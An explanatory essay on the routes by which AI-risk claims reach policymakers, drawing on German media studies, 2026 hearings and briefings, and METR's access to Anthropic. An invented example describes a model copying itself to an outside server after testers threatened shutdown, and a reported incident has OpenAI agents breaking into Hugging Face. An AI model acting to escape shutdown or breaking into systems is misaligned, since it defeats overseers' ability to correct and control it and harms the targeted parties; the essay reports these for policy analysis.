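# How claims about advanced AI risk reach governments through the media, public commentary and personal networks

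## What are the routes from an AI risk claim to a policymaker?

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that the most capable artificial intelligence systems will cause harm on a very large scale. It includes deliberate misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Governments have to decide how much weight to give these dangers, but most policymakers (legislators, ministers, officials and their staff) cannot check the technical claims themselves, so they rely on experts. Some of these experts sit on appointed panels, while others reach policymakers through newspapers, open letters, private briefings or personal acquaintance.

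Experts disagree about the size of the danger, and claims that it is exaggerated reach policymakers by the same routes as warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe for humanity, while LeCun thinks such fears are badly overblown. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) describes a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 at which Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also testified, and the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of a cataclysm.

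### Formal bodies and informal channels

A formal advisory body is a group that a government or international organisation appoints to give expert advice under a stated mandate, usually with rules on membership, conflicts of interest and publication. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in the United States fits this definition closely. NIST, the standards agency that supports the committee, gives its terms in the *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024). The committee advises the President on subjects including progress toward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The Secretary of Commerce appoints between 9 and 35 members. Those who serve as individual experts file a confidential financial disclosure every year and take ethics training. The committee must report to the President and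 Congress at least once every three years, and the public can inspect its records.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is an international example. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose any conflict of interest. They produce one report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and their mandate excludes military AI. Over 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March 2026. No UN office reviews or approves the panel's findings.

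An informal channel is any route by which an expert claim reaches a policymaker without passing through a formal advisory body. "Informal" describes the procedure and implies nothing about quality. A formal body can be inactive. NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* listed no scheduled meetings when NIST updated it in July 2026. A formal body can also consist largely of interested parties. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) names the first 13 members of the President's science council, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen. Scientific American counted at least nine billionaires and one university researcher among the 13.

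American law regulates advice from groups more strictly than advice from individuals. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, explain that since 1972 an advisory group set up or controlled by the President or an agency has generally needed a charter, a balanced membership and open meetings if it includes even one person from outside the federal government. The rules exempt groups that officials assemble to collect individual advice or to exchange facts. An official who asks six company scientists for their separate opinions, without seeking a joint recommendation, can therefore probably stay outside the Act. On chartered committees, members who represent an industry or another interest undergo no conflict-of-interest review, because they are expected to speak for that interest. The Act covers only the executive branch, so it doesn't restrict whom senators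 consult or how.

Expert advice can also reach policymakers through the media without their having commissioned it. Grundmann (2016), in *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies*, argues that expertise is a relation between a person and a client who wants guidance and trusts that person to give it. In his typology, scientists serve governments through advisory committees and reach citizens through the media. But policymakers read newspapers too, and Petersen and Heinrichs, in *Warum lesen PolitikerInnen Zeitung?* ("Why do politicians read the newspaper?"), report that German politicians draw scientific knowledge from the daily press much as other people do. *Mass-Mediated Expertise as Informal Policy Advice* (2010), a study of German decision makers, treats the expert knowledge that policymakers encounter in media coverage, rather than in advice addressed to them, as a kind of policy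 advice with five functions of its own. Policymakers who receive advice this way decide afterwards whether the person in the article counts as an expert.

### The routes, from the farthest to the nearest

Press coverage is the least direct route to a policymaker. An expert talks to a reporter, an editor decides whether the story runs and under what headline, and the policymaker reads it along with everyone else. The expert doesn't control the wording or who reads the story. Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* on 25 November 2026 that leading Democrats were demanding new restrictions on AI. They were reacting to stories in Axios, the news outlet she writes for, about safety alarms inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The politicians learned of these internal alarms through reporters.

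In public commentary, experts speak for themselves through essays, open letters, books and videos. They control the wording but still can't choose who reads or hears it. Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 took this route and went viral. In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, the policy adviser Sam Silverman says that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. Policymakers often learn of such commentary through press reports.

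In direct outreach, experts choose which policymakers to approach. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, describes how this works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whose researchers study dangers that could end civilisation. To create an all-party parliamentary group, an informal cross-party group in the UK Parliament, the researchers wrote a short paper, kept a database of parliamentarians and their interests, and adapted a standard message to each of them. They then used cold emails, events and MPs' surgeries for constituents to get the sign-off the group needed from ten MPs. For a session with the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, *Pathways* advises following a script and not improvising. Political scientists would call these researchers policy entrepreneurs,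 people or groups who work to get policymakers to take up a problem or a solution.

People in a policymaker's personal network do not need to seek access, because the policymaker already knows them. They may be staff advisers, fellows (specialists whom an outside programme places in a government office for a limited time) or heads of companies. One person can hold several positions at once. Huang, for example, can advise the President as a member of the science council, which has a charter, and can also talk to him informally, in conversations that no charter governs.

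Networks matter more when their members think alike. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and remedies and bring those beliefs into policy. Coxon, Alex Turner (formerly of Google DeepMind) and Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly of OpenAI) appear to be members of one, because all three told the New York council that the companies' present course is dangerous. A policymaker who hears the same view from three such people may not have heard three independent opinions.

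The more directly an expert reaches a policymaker, the more the expert can control the message and answer questions about it, and the less outsiders can see of it. A rival expert can rebut a newspaper article the next morning but will probably never hear about a remark made over dinner. Claims also change routes, as when Coxon went from a viral text to a council chamber in about a month.

### Hearings, closed briefings and consultations

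Some occasions that look official still count as informal channels under the definition above, because the speaker addresses the legislator directly rather than through an appointed body of experts.

A committee hearing has an official convenor, a stated subject and normally a public record. It has no standing membership, and no rule requires its witnesses to reflect the range of expert opinion as a group or to pass the ethics checks that advisory committee members face. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) covered a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026 about the risk that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, act beyond human control. Part of the hearing dealt with a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. Chris Painter, president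 of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told the senators that agents now work too fast and in too great a volume for humans to supervise in detail. Nobody was responsible for turning the testimony into a joint expert finding, and the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

Hearings have the power to compel witnesses, which the American advisory committee's charter does not grant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear in New York only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Menin, and their representatives testified under oath. But the power has limits, since Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after the city issued a subpoena.

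A closed briefing called by one legislator has far fewer formal requirements. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, broke the news on 9 September 2026 that Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, would gather senators of both parties to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named the speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. The speakers had real expertise and both parties were invited. But Sanders already favoured a ban on superintelligence (AI smarter than the most intelligent humans), and such a briefing does not have to balance the speakers, disclose their interests or publish what they say.

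Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had used the closed format on a larger scale in 2023, with nine "AI Insight Forums". Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that technology executives got extraordinary access and that the Senate never released a comprehensive record. They are not neutral, because they wrote to Schumer at the time to object. Still, the lack of a comprehensive record makes it harder to know which claims the senators heard.

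In a public consultation, a government department or parliamentary committee starts the exchange by publishing a question, and anyone may reply. The Cambridge researchers answered a House of Lords call for evidence with a concise paper on AI, then replied to follow-up questions. A consultation usually leaves a published record. Companies, campaign groups and professors can all respond, so the officials who read the replies have to decide whose evidence counts.

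### Noticing, believing and acting

A policymaker who receives a claim by one of these routes may notice the issue, come to believe the claim, or act on it. People who talk about the "influence" of a warning often treat these effects as one, though each would need its own evidence.

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues get attention, not over what people conclude about them. House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI the same week as Coxon's warning. If the warning led them to do so, that would be agenda-setting, whatever the committee went on to decide. To show this, a researcher would count speeches, questions or hearings over time and check whether the warning came first, but timing alone is not enough. Peter van Aelst, in *Media, political agendas and public policy*, points out that politicians and journalists often respond to the same outside event, which gives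 a false impression that one group is following the other. The break-in at Hugging Face could have produced both the headlines and the Senate hearing without either causing the other. Politicians also influence the press, since they supply much of its material.

It is harder to find out what policymakers believe. Studies of political agendas can't show this because, as van Aelst notes, researchers look at politicians' words and deeds and hardly ever ask them what is on their minds. Public remarks are also weak evidence of belief. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said "This is scary stuff" on a television talk show in September 2026. The remark shows that he had noticed the issue, but not which claims he accepts. Better evidence would come from privately asking the same policymakers the same factual question before and after they encountered a claim, and comparing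 their answers with those of colleagues who never encountered it.

Framing further complicates the measurement. To frame an issue is to present it so that one aspect, such as safety, jobs or rivalry with China, defines the problem. When Menin asked how to balance AI development against the race with China, Turner replied that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, is also an adversary. His answer turned a question about rivalry into one about safety. A listener could adopt his frame without changing any estimate of the risk, and might well support a different remedy as a result.

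Evidence that a claim led to action has to include a bill, rule or budget line, drafts or testimony connecting it to the claim, and some reason to think it would not have happened anyway. Van Aelst separates symbolic agendas, which consist mostly of words, from substantial ones such as legislation and spending. In the research he reviews, every study that found a strong media effect had measured a symbolic agenda. Effects on legislation were much weaker, and researchers found hardly any on budgets. Events in September 2026 seem to fit that pattern. Dozens of members of Congress were promoting AI proposals, but the Hindustan Times reported little sign that Congress would pass a law on AI models. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, were already reporting on the gap between alarm about AI risk and agreement in Congress.

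Legislators who think the danger is imaginary may still act if polls show that voters care about AI. Hickok and Rotenberg report that more than half of voters in the 2026 midterm elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Experts' own accounts of their influence are not conclusive evidence. The Cambridge centre claimed a significant effect on British and international policy in a case study for the national assessment of university research, which rewards such claims. The British results it could cite were a new parliamentary group and a campaign for a bill, but no law.

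The influence of claims that AI risk is exaggerated is hard to trace. These claims succeed when a bill fails or is never written, and bills fail for so many reasons that a researcher would struggle to credit any one argument.

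## How does expertise in the media work as policy advice?

### The German interviews

A policymaker who reads an expert's warning in a newspaper may use it, even though it is not advice in the ordinary sense. To find out how, Imme Petersen and Harald Heinrichs interviewed 39 legislators, members of the executive and representatives of civil-society associations who helped to make German policy on stem cell research or public health. *Mass-Mediated Expertise as Informal Policy Advice* presents the results of their study, which ran from May 2005 to October 2006. *Medialization of Science as a Prerequisite of Its Legitimization and Political Relevance* (Peters, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2008) describes the larger project, whose researchers also surveyed about 400 German scientists by post, interviewed 20 heads of press offices at scientific institutions and analysed 240 newspaper articles.

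Epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations, gives governments grounds for regulating other things, such as smoking. Stem cell research was itself the target of regulation, because some of it used human embryos. Advanced AI resembles both, because governments want AI researchers to tell them how dangerous the systems are and may also have to restrict what those researchers do.

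The interviewees spent an average of one to two working hours a day on the media. They preferred print, especially three newspapers (the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and Berlin's Tagesspiegel) and the press digests that almost every German political institution compiles for its own staff. They spent the most time on online news tickers, but regarded them only as the quickest source. In the evening they watched the television news to check how their political messages had come across, though they learned little new from it.

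These people relied on newspapers even though they could also consult commissions, hearings and commissioned reports. They told Petersen and Heinrichs that media reports are easy to get, up to date and understandable, and that journalists put a finding into its political and social context. A scientist's report to a ministry may have none of these advantages. They also complained, sometimes harshly, when journalists simplified too much, and called such reports distorted, superficial or sensationalist. But they believed they knew how to read each newspaper and could allow for its faults.

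Politicians also want the latest findings because they expect them to be the most persuasive. Petersen and Heinrichs argue that when rival politicians compete for new results, they push the debate beyond what scientists have established. Each side then finds its own experts, and scientific advice loses authority because the public can see the experts disagree.

### Five uses of coverage

Peters and colleagues identify five functions of media coverage in policymaking, apart from its role in presenting politics to the public. An invented example may make them easier to tell apart. Suppose a national newspaper interviews an engineer who has just left a frontier developer. She says the company's newest model copied itself to an outside server in 3 of 100 test runs after testers told it they would shut it down. She expects the same to happen outside the laboratory within a year. The next day,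 the company's chief scientist replies that the test was contrived and her fears are overblown. A member of parliament reads both accounts.

**Monitoring and early warning.** Policymakers follow the news to learn which topics are coming up in their field and what their competitors are doing about them. The member of parliament, who sits on a technology committee, sees that AI systems copying themselves are in the news and that another party's spokesman has already commented. She will probably face questions about it, so she asks her staff for a briefing note. Some of the German interviewees disliked this agenda-setting because a scientific story could pressure them to act at an inconvenient time.

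**Media response as a sign of success and relevance.** Politicians use coverage to judge how well their own initiatives are doing. Peters and colleagues think it likely that they drop initiatives that get no response and look for fields that get a lot. They also suspect that politicians judge other people the same way, so that a scientist with frequent and favourable coverage looks important. If five more outlets interview the engineer, the member may invite her to the committee because of the coverage. The committee may also invite the chief scientist because journalists now call him whenever they need someone to say that the danger is exaggerated.

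**Media coverage gives politicians a stock of arguments and phrases.** They can build a speech from the events, dates, metaphors and symbols in past coverage of an issue. The member might quote "three in a hundred" from the interview in a debate, without mentioning that the testers had threatened the model. An opponent might borrow the chief scientist's comparison of the test to hiring an actor to play a burglar and then calling the police. Speakers can go on using both phrases even after other researchers have repeated the test and found something different.

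**An image of society.** Policymakers also read the news to learn about the world outside politics. They look for problems that could threaten the government's standing, and for signs of whether the public would welcome a new proposal. The member concludes from the readers' letters and the comment pieces that voters are nervous about AI and would accept a law requiring tests. She could be wrong, because the people who write to newspapers may not resemble her voters. But she can judge the mood of the country correctly whether or not the model copied itself.

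**Factual information and opinion formation.** Policymakers, like other readers, use the media to learn facts and form opinions. The member had not known that anyone tested AI models for self-copying. Now she does, and she may also come to believe that a model will escape within a year.

Only this last function requires the member to take a view on whether the engineer is right, and she may do so without checking anything, because the article sounded reasonable. With the other four, she can ask for the briefing note, invite the engineer, quote the number and propose the law without ever deciding whether the danger is real. This helps explain how a claim can be prominent in politics while few politicians could say why they believe it. It also means that refuting a claim doesn't necessarily end its political influence, because a refutation adds to the coverage, and for some of the functions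 coverage is itself a reason for interest.

The interviews are good evidence that policymakers use the media in these ways. They are weaker evidence about the effects, because Petersen and Heinrichs asked people about their habits and did not follow particular decisions to see whether an article changed them. The researchers also inferred some of the steps. Peters and colleagues write that opinions formed from the media are "presumably" relevant to politics when the reader is a decision maker. The 2010 article goes further and finds support for a significant impact on policy processes. Hanimann (2024) cites it, among other studies, for the claim that expert knowledge helps people to understand policy problems, form opinions and eventually make political decisions. The interviews are better support for the effects on understanding and opinion than for the effect on decisions.

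### How scientists adapt to the media

The media select what policymakers get to read, and scientists know this. In medialization, politics or science adapts to what the media select and reward. Peters and colleagues think the medialization of politics and that of science are connected, because once politicians take their cues from the media, institutions that depend on politicians for money and permission have to perform well in the media too.

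In a survey of stem cell researchers and epidemiologists, about 70 per cent had spoken to journalists in the previous three years, and 21 per cent had done so more than ten times. Scientists with many publications or a leading position had the most contact, and whether they enjoyed it made little difference to how much they had. Among those with media contact, 42 per cent thought it had helped their careers and 3 per cent thought it had harmed them. The survey probably overstates how often the average researcher speaks to journalists, because older and more productive scientists were more likely to be in the sample.

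When scientists were asked what mattered in deciding whether to talk to a journalist, 82 per cent named the risk of misquotation and 80 per cent the unpredictability of journalists. But 97 per cent named a more positive public attitude to research, and 89 per cent influence on public debate. Only a quarter were concerned that media contact did not fit scientific culture. Of those who had dealt with journalists, 77 per cent called the experience mainly good. Peters and colleagues conclude that scientists judge coverage largely by whether it helps their cause, and can forgive some inaccuracy if it does.

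Results were similar in other countries. Peters (2008), in *Wissenschaft in der Öffentlichkeit* ("Science in public"), presents data from a 2005 survey of 1,354 researchers in the same two fields in Germany, France, Britain, Japan and the United States. Across the five countries, 57 per cent were mostly pleased with their latest dealings with the media and 6 per cent were mostly dissatisfied, according to CORDIS's *Scientists contacts with media mostly positive, survey reveals*.

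Institutions also influence which expertise reaches the media. German universities and research centres commonly issued several hundred press releases a year, and press officers said the media often used them fairly uncritically, sometimes without naming the source. Nearly a third of the scientists needed their employer's approval before speaking to a journalist. Press offices chose scientists partly for their willingness to follow the media's rules. Many offices wanted their institution to appear in the media as often as possible, provided the mention wasn't damaging.

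These habits change the claims that reach a policymaker. In the German case, press officers presented basic research in terms of the patients it might one day help, because journalists and funders responded to benefits. This made biomedical science seem more practical than it was. An AI safety researcher who wants coverage faces similar incentives, although the most newsworthy feature of the work may be harm rather than benefit. Journalists favour surprise, conflict, damage and well-known people. The invented engineer's story has a culprit, a number and a deadline. A colleague who said that the result depended heavily on how the testers worded the threat, and that nobody yet knew how to interpret it, would be less likely to get into the paper. The chief scientist's flat dismissal would be more likely to appear than the colleague's doubts, because it supplies the conflict. Medialization probably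 reduces coverage of uncertain, intermediate views more than it favours either side of the debate.

Journalists also select which expert statements to report. Newspapers compete for readers, so reporters have reason to choose quotations that will hold attention, as IRPP's *Expert Views in the Media during Canadian and Swedish Elections* points out. Some researchers attribute all such choices to a "media logic" that governs both journalists and scientists. *The Performativity of “Media Logic” in the Mass Mediation of Science* criticises the heavy use of this term to explain whatever happens in media production. The criticism is relevant to AI coverage, where a distorted story may have a more specific cause, such as a company's press release or an expert who exaggerated.

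Peters and colleagues found little sign that press offices changed the research itself rather than its public image. The press officers mostly defended their scientists' freedom to choose topics, even unpopular ones. But the survey of scientists contained some evidence of an effect on research, so the question remains open. As Peters and colleagues note, a survey taken at one time also could not show that medialization was increasing.

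The way the press portrayed a field also implied what government should do about it. Articles on epidemiology treated the science as a sound basis for regulation and objected to political interference in it. Articles on stem cells used three other patterns, which the project called sport, guild and hubris. In the sport pattern, national teams of scientists compete, and government should help its own team win. In the guild pattern, scientists are a profession that either polices itself well or puts its own interests before society's. In the hubris pattern, unscrupulous scientists dream of unlimited power, and government has to protect the public from them.

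AI coverage seems to fit the stem cell patterns better than the epidemiological one. Julie Menin's question in New York about the race with China belongs to the sport pattern. Arguments over whether companies can be left to test their own models belong to the guild pattern, and the picture of engineers racing to build something cleverer than humanity is close to the hubris pattern. None of these patterns shows how large the risk is, but a policymaker who absorbs one is already part of the way to choosing a policy.

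### The media as information and as arena

The German list explains what policymakers can get from the news, but not which of them gain most from it. The political scientists Peter van Aelst and Stefaan Walgrave address this in *Information and Arena*, arguing that the media serve elected politicians as both a source of information and an arena. As a source of information, the media tell politicians about problems, public opinion and other politicians' plans. Politicians can simply learn this, or they can exploit the attention a story has created. As an arena, the media are where politicians compete to become known and to have their version of an issue accepted.

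Most of the German functions concern information. Politicians take information in when they use the media for early warning, an image of society and factual learning, and they exploit it when they borrow a phrase for a speech. Media response makes sense as a measure of success only because there is an arena in which politicians win or lose.

The media's two roles, as a source of information and as an arena, favour different politicians. Ministers have the advantage in the arena because their power gets them into the news more easily. Opposition politicians gain more from the information, since much news is negative and they can blame the government for it. Van Aelst and Walgrave cite Danish research by Gunnar Thesen, who found that opposition parties ask more parliamentary questions about an issue when its coverage is negative, and are especially active when the story blames the government.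 An opposition member could therefore do more with the engineer's claim than the minister for technology, who would have more use for the chief scientist.

Politicians also choose stories that suit what they already think. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, most Dutch press coverage of immigration presented Islam as a threat. Right-wing parties spoke in similar terms, but most other parties rejected this framing and kept their own.

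Helfer (2016), in *How politics becomes news and news becomes politics*, tested such reactions in an experiment that showed short, fictional news reports to members of the Dutch and Swiss lower houses. She systematically varied whether a report carried the logo of a quality or a popular newspaper, described a good or a bad development, rested on a government announcement or the newspaper's own investigation, and blamed politicians or something else. She also varied whether the member's party "owned" the subject, meaning that voters associated the party with it, as they associate Greens with air pollution. Members then marked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would take political action, and whether they would raise the report if their parliamentary party met that day.

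Helfer's main finding is that politicians' reactions to news depend largely on the content of the report and are not automatic. The issue covered was among the most important factors, both for the individual politician and for the party. Because Helfer controlled what the politicians read, the study is stronger evidence than a comparison of headlines with speeches. However, it measured only what politicians said they would do, and it used familiar subjects such as unemployment, immigration and abortion.

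Helfer cites a survey of Finnish members of parliament that is valuable because it asked about party meetings, which outsiders rarely see. Almost half said that issues often or very often came up in these meetings because of media attention, and 91 per cent said the same of the public question hour. The press seems to influence what politicians raise in front of an audience more than what they discuss among themselves, though it matters in both places.

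No party clearly owns AI risk as an issue. In the United States, the independent Bernie Sanders and the Republican Josh Hawley have both expressed alarm about it. If Helfer's result carries over, politicians may react less to a claim about loss of control than to one about AI and unemployment, which is a familiar issue for parties of the left. Experts who want attention would then have an incentive to tie their warnings to jobs, children or national security. This may get them attention but lead policymakers to work on those problems instead of loss of control.

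Van Aelst and Walgrave found plenty of evidence that politicians act on news but almost no studies of what they learn from it. Researchers therefore know least about how politicians use news to gather facts and form opinions, which is the use that would matter most for an accurate understanding of AI risk.

### From German newspapers to AI

Some of these results should apply to AI, because politicians need early warning and material for speeches whatever the subject. But the study is based on interviews with 39 people in one country, so it can show that people use the media in a particular way, not how common this is or whether American senators or officials in Beijing do the same. The interviewees also said that stem cells were the only scientific subject to have reached the front page and become a political controversy, while most science stayed on the science pages. The study is therefore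 more informative about AI when the subject is politically prominent, as it was in September 2026, than about the years when mainly specialists read about it.

The media have also changed. The German policymakers read the same few newspapers, and their colleagues had probably seen any article that appeared in the office press digest. Coverage was therefore a usable but crude measure of relevance. People who follow different accounts on social media cannot assume that others have seen the same post. They may look at the number of views instead, but this is weak evidence of whether the viewers live in their country, let alone vote there. Such posts probably give early warning faster, since an expert's claim can reach a legislator before any reporter has asked a second expert about it.

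Podcasts could serve policymakers' factual learning better or worse than short newspaper articles do. An expert who talks for two hours can explain doubts that a newspaper would cut. But the German interviewees valued journalists for selecting, summarising and adding context, and a long conversation with a friendly host may include none of that. The host may also know too little to challenge a weak claim.

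The biggest difference is in the experts. The scientists in the German survey worked at universities, clinics and research institutes. They agreed strongly that researchers should inform the public only after publishing in a scientific journal, and press offices relied on journals to tell good work from bad. Someone competent had therefore usually read the work before a politician heard of it, though this did not guarantee that every claim was true. Much of the knowledge about advanced AI is held inside companies. An engineer who describes an internal test to a reporter may be the only source outsiders have, with no published paper for the reporter or the politician to check.

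Universities and AI developers also have different interests as employers. A university press office gains when its scientists appear in the news with an important finding. A frontier developer's press office gains from some claims about the power of its models and loses from others, such as a report that the company cannot control them. An employee who wants to make such a report public may have to resign or leak it. The German survey has no equivalent, because its scientists mostly wanted the public to think better of their field, and so did their employers.

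Public trust in science may not extend to company scientists either. Peters and colleagues note that people trusted science more than politics or business mainly because they believed it was independent and served the common good, and less because they thought scientists were more competent. A company's chief scientist may be highly competent and still lack that kind of trust, whether he warns of catastrophe or dismisses it. Someone who has just left the company regains some of that trust, and so may be more persuasive than a former colleague who knows more.

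## Why is knowledge of advanced AI held by few people, and why does it age quickly?

### Who builds the models

Frontier developers can keep so much to themselves because almost nobody else builds models like theirs. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses the research organisation Epoch AI's list of notable models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models listed for 2025, or 91.6 per cent, and universities produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42. Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, so the list isn't a full count, but no reasonable change in their choices would bring universities close to the companies.

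Most organisations cannot afford to train a leading AI model. These models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a training run can last more than 100 days. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Outsiders cannot easily estimate the price of a single training run, because several of the largest developers no longer disclose the size of their models, the amount of data or the length of training. Developers also released 80 of the 95 notable models without the code used to train them. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the Stanford figures.

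People trained in AI are less concentrated than the models. In the United States and Canada, industry employed 62.75 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2024, academia 31.59 per cent and government less than 5 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Industry's share had fallen from a peak of 77 per cent in 2022, as Boston notes in *AI in Academia*, and all the recent growth in numbers went to universities. But a professor with the same education as an OpenAI engineer can't examine OpenAI's training runs. A government that recruits so few specialists will often have to ask outsiders what a technical result means.

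### What only insiders can see

An investigation at Anthropic in 2026 gives some idea of how much the public record can miss. METR, the nonprofit whose president testified to the Senate in September, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers examined data on training, computing power and test results, and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they also learned about three recent models that Anthropic had not released, the last of which finished training that autumn.

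METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR's estimate was 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR said its estimate was higher because it included the unreleased models. The blogger Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The result surprised specialists. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected improvement to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast that year.

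Outsiders can read METR's conclusions but can't check most of them. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Readers must therefore take METR's estimate that the use of AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration largely on trust, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason to withhold them, but it would apply to almost anything important that an evaluator might discover about why progress is rapid.

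Insiders can also be wrong. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. A former employee who repeated the number to a senator would be honestly reporting what colleagues believed, but the senator could not easily find out that METR had discounted it.

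A few outside organisations have partial access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, some of them before release. METR has about 30 staff and gets its money mainly from private philanthropy, although the major AI companies give it free computing credits. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to what its own risk assessors have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a three-tier system, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and need no approval. METR can also publish its own assessments of risks and incidents inside the company. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow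 categories it defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

This arrangement partly addresses a worry among researchers that developers could sway independent reviews by controlling access and publication, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. It still depends on one company's willingness to let the evaluators in. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who comments in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

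Policymakers who want to know what the newest systems can do depend on developers' disclosures, on the few evaluators to whom developers give access, and on people who leave the companies, such as the researcher whose resignation made the news in September 2026. Sceptics also depend on the companies. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He relies on figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI, and uses little from Anthropic because it has not published data of the same quality.

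### The April 2026 House roundtable

Members of a House Oversight subcommittee showed this dependence in April 2026 at a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives, academics and businesses that use AI. Anthropic had recently announced a model called Mythos and said only selected customers could use it, because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity that it appeared able to hack banks, government agencies and large corporations. The Associated Press reported that many members openly worried about such disclosures.

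Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He then urged the government to fund safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would set sensible limits in time.

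The members could not easily judge the Mythos claim because Anthropic had built the model, described its abilities and chosen who could use it. A legislator who wanted a second opinion would have had to find one of the selected customers or an evaluator with access. Restricting access was prudent if the claim was accurate, but it made the claim harder to check, whether or not Anthropic had exaggerated, and could leave policymakers with only the company's word.

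Anthropic's announcement gave members something specific to worry about, but AP reported that they also asked about sexual deepfakes, energy use, federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, and how to attract AI firms to their districts. AP did not report whether anyone changed their mind about Mythos or AI risk in general.

### How fast a finding ages

Even a legislator who gets good information soon has to check it again. The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, so the figure reflects the task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

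If the time horizon doubles every T months, then after t months a finding is too low by a factor of

2^(t/T).

Suppose that in January the best model has a time horizon of two hours, and that the horizon doubles every four months. By July, the horizon has doubled 6/4 = 1.5 times, which is a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so the best model can manage tasks of nearly six hours. By the following January, it has doubled three times, which is a factor of 2^3 = 8, and has reached 16 hours. An official who still relies on a briefing from a year earlier thinks the best model can do part of a morning's work, when it can do two working days' work.

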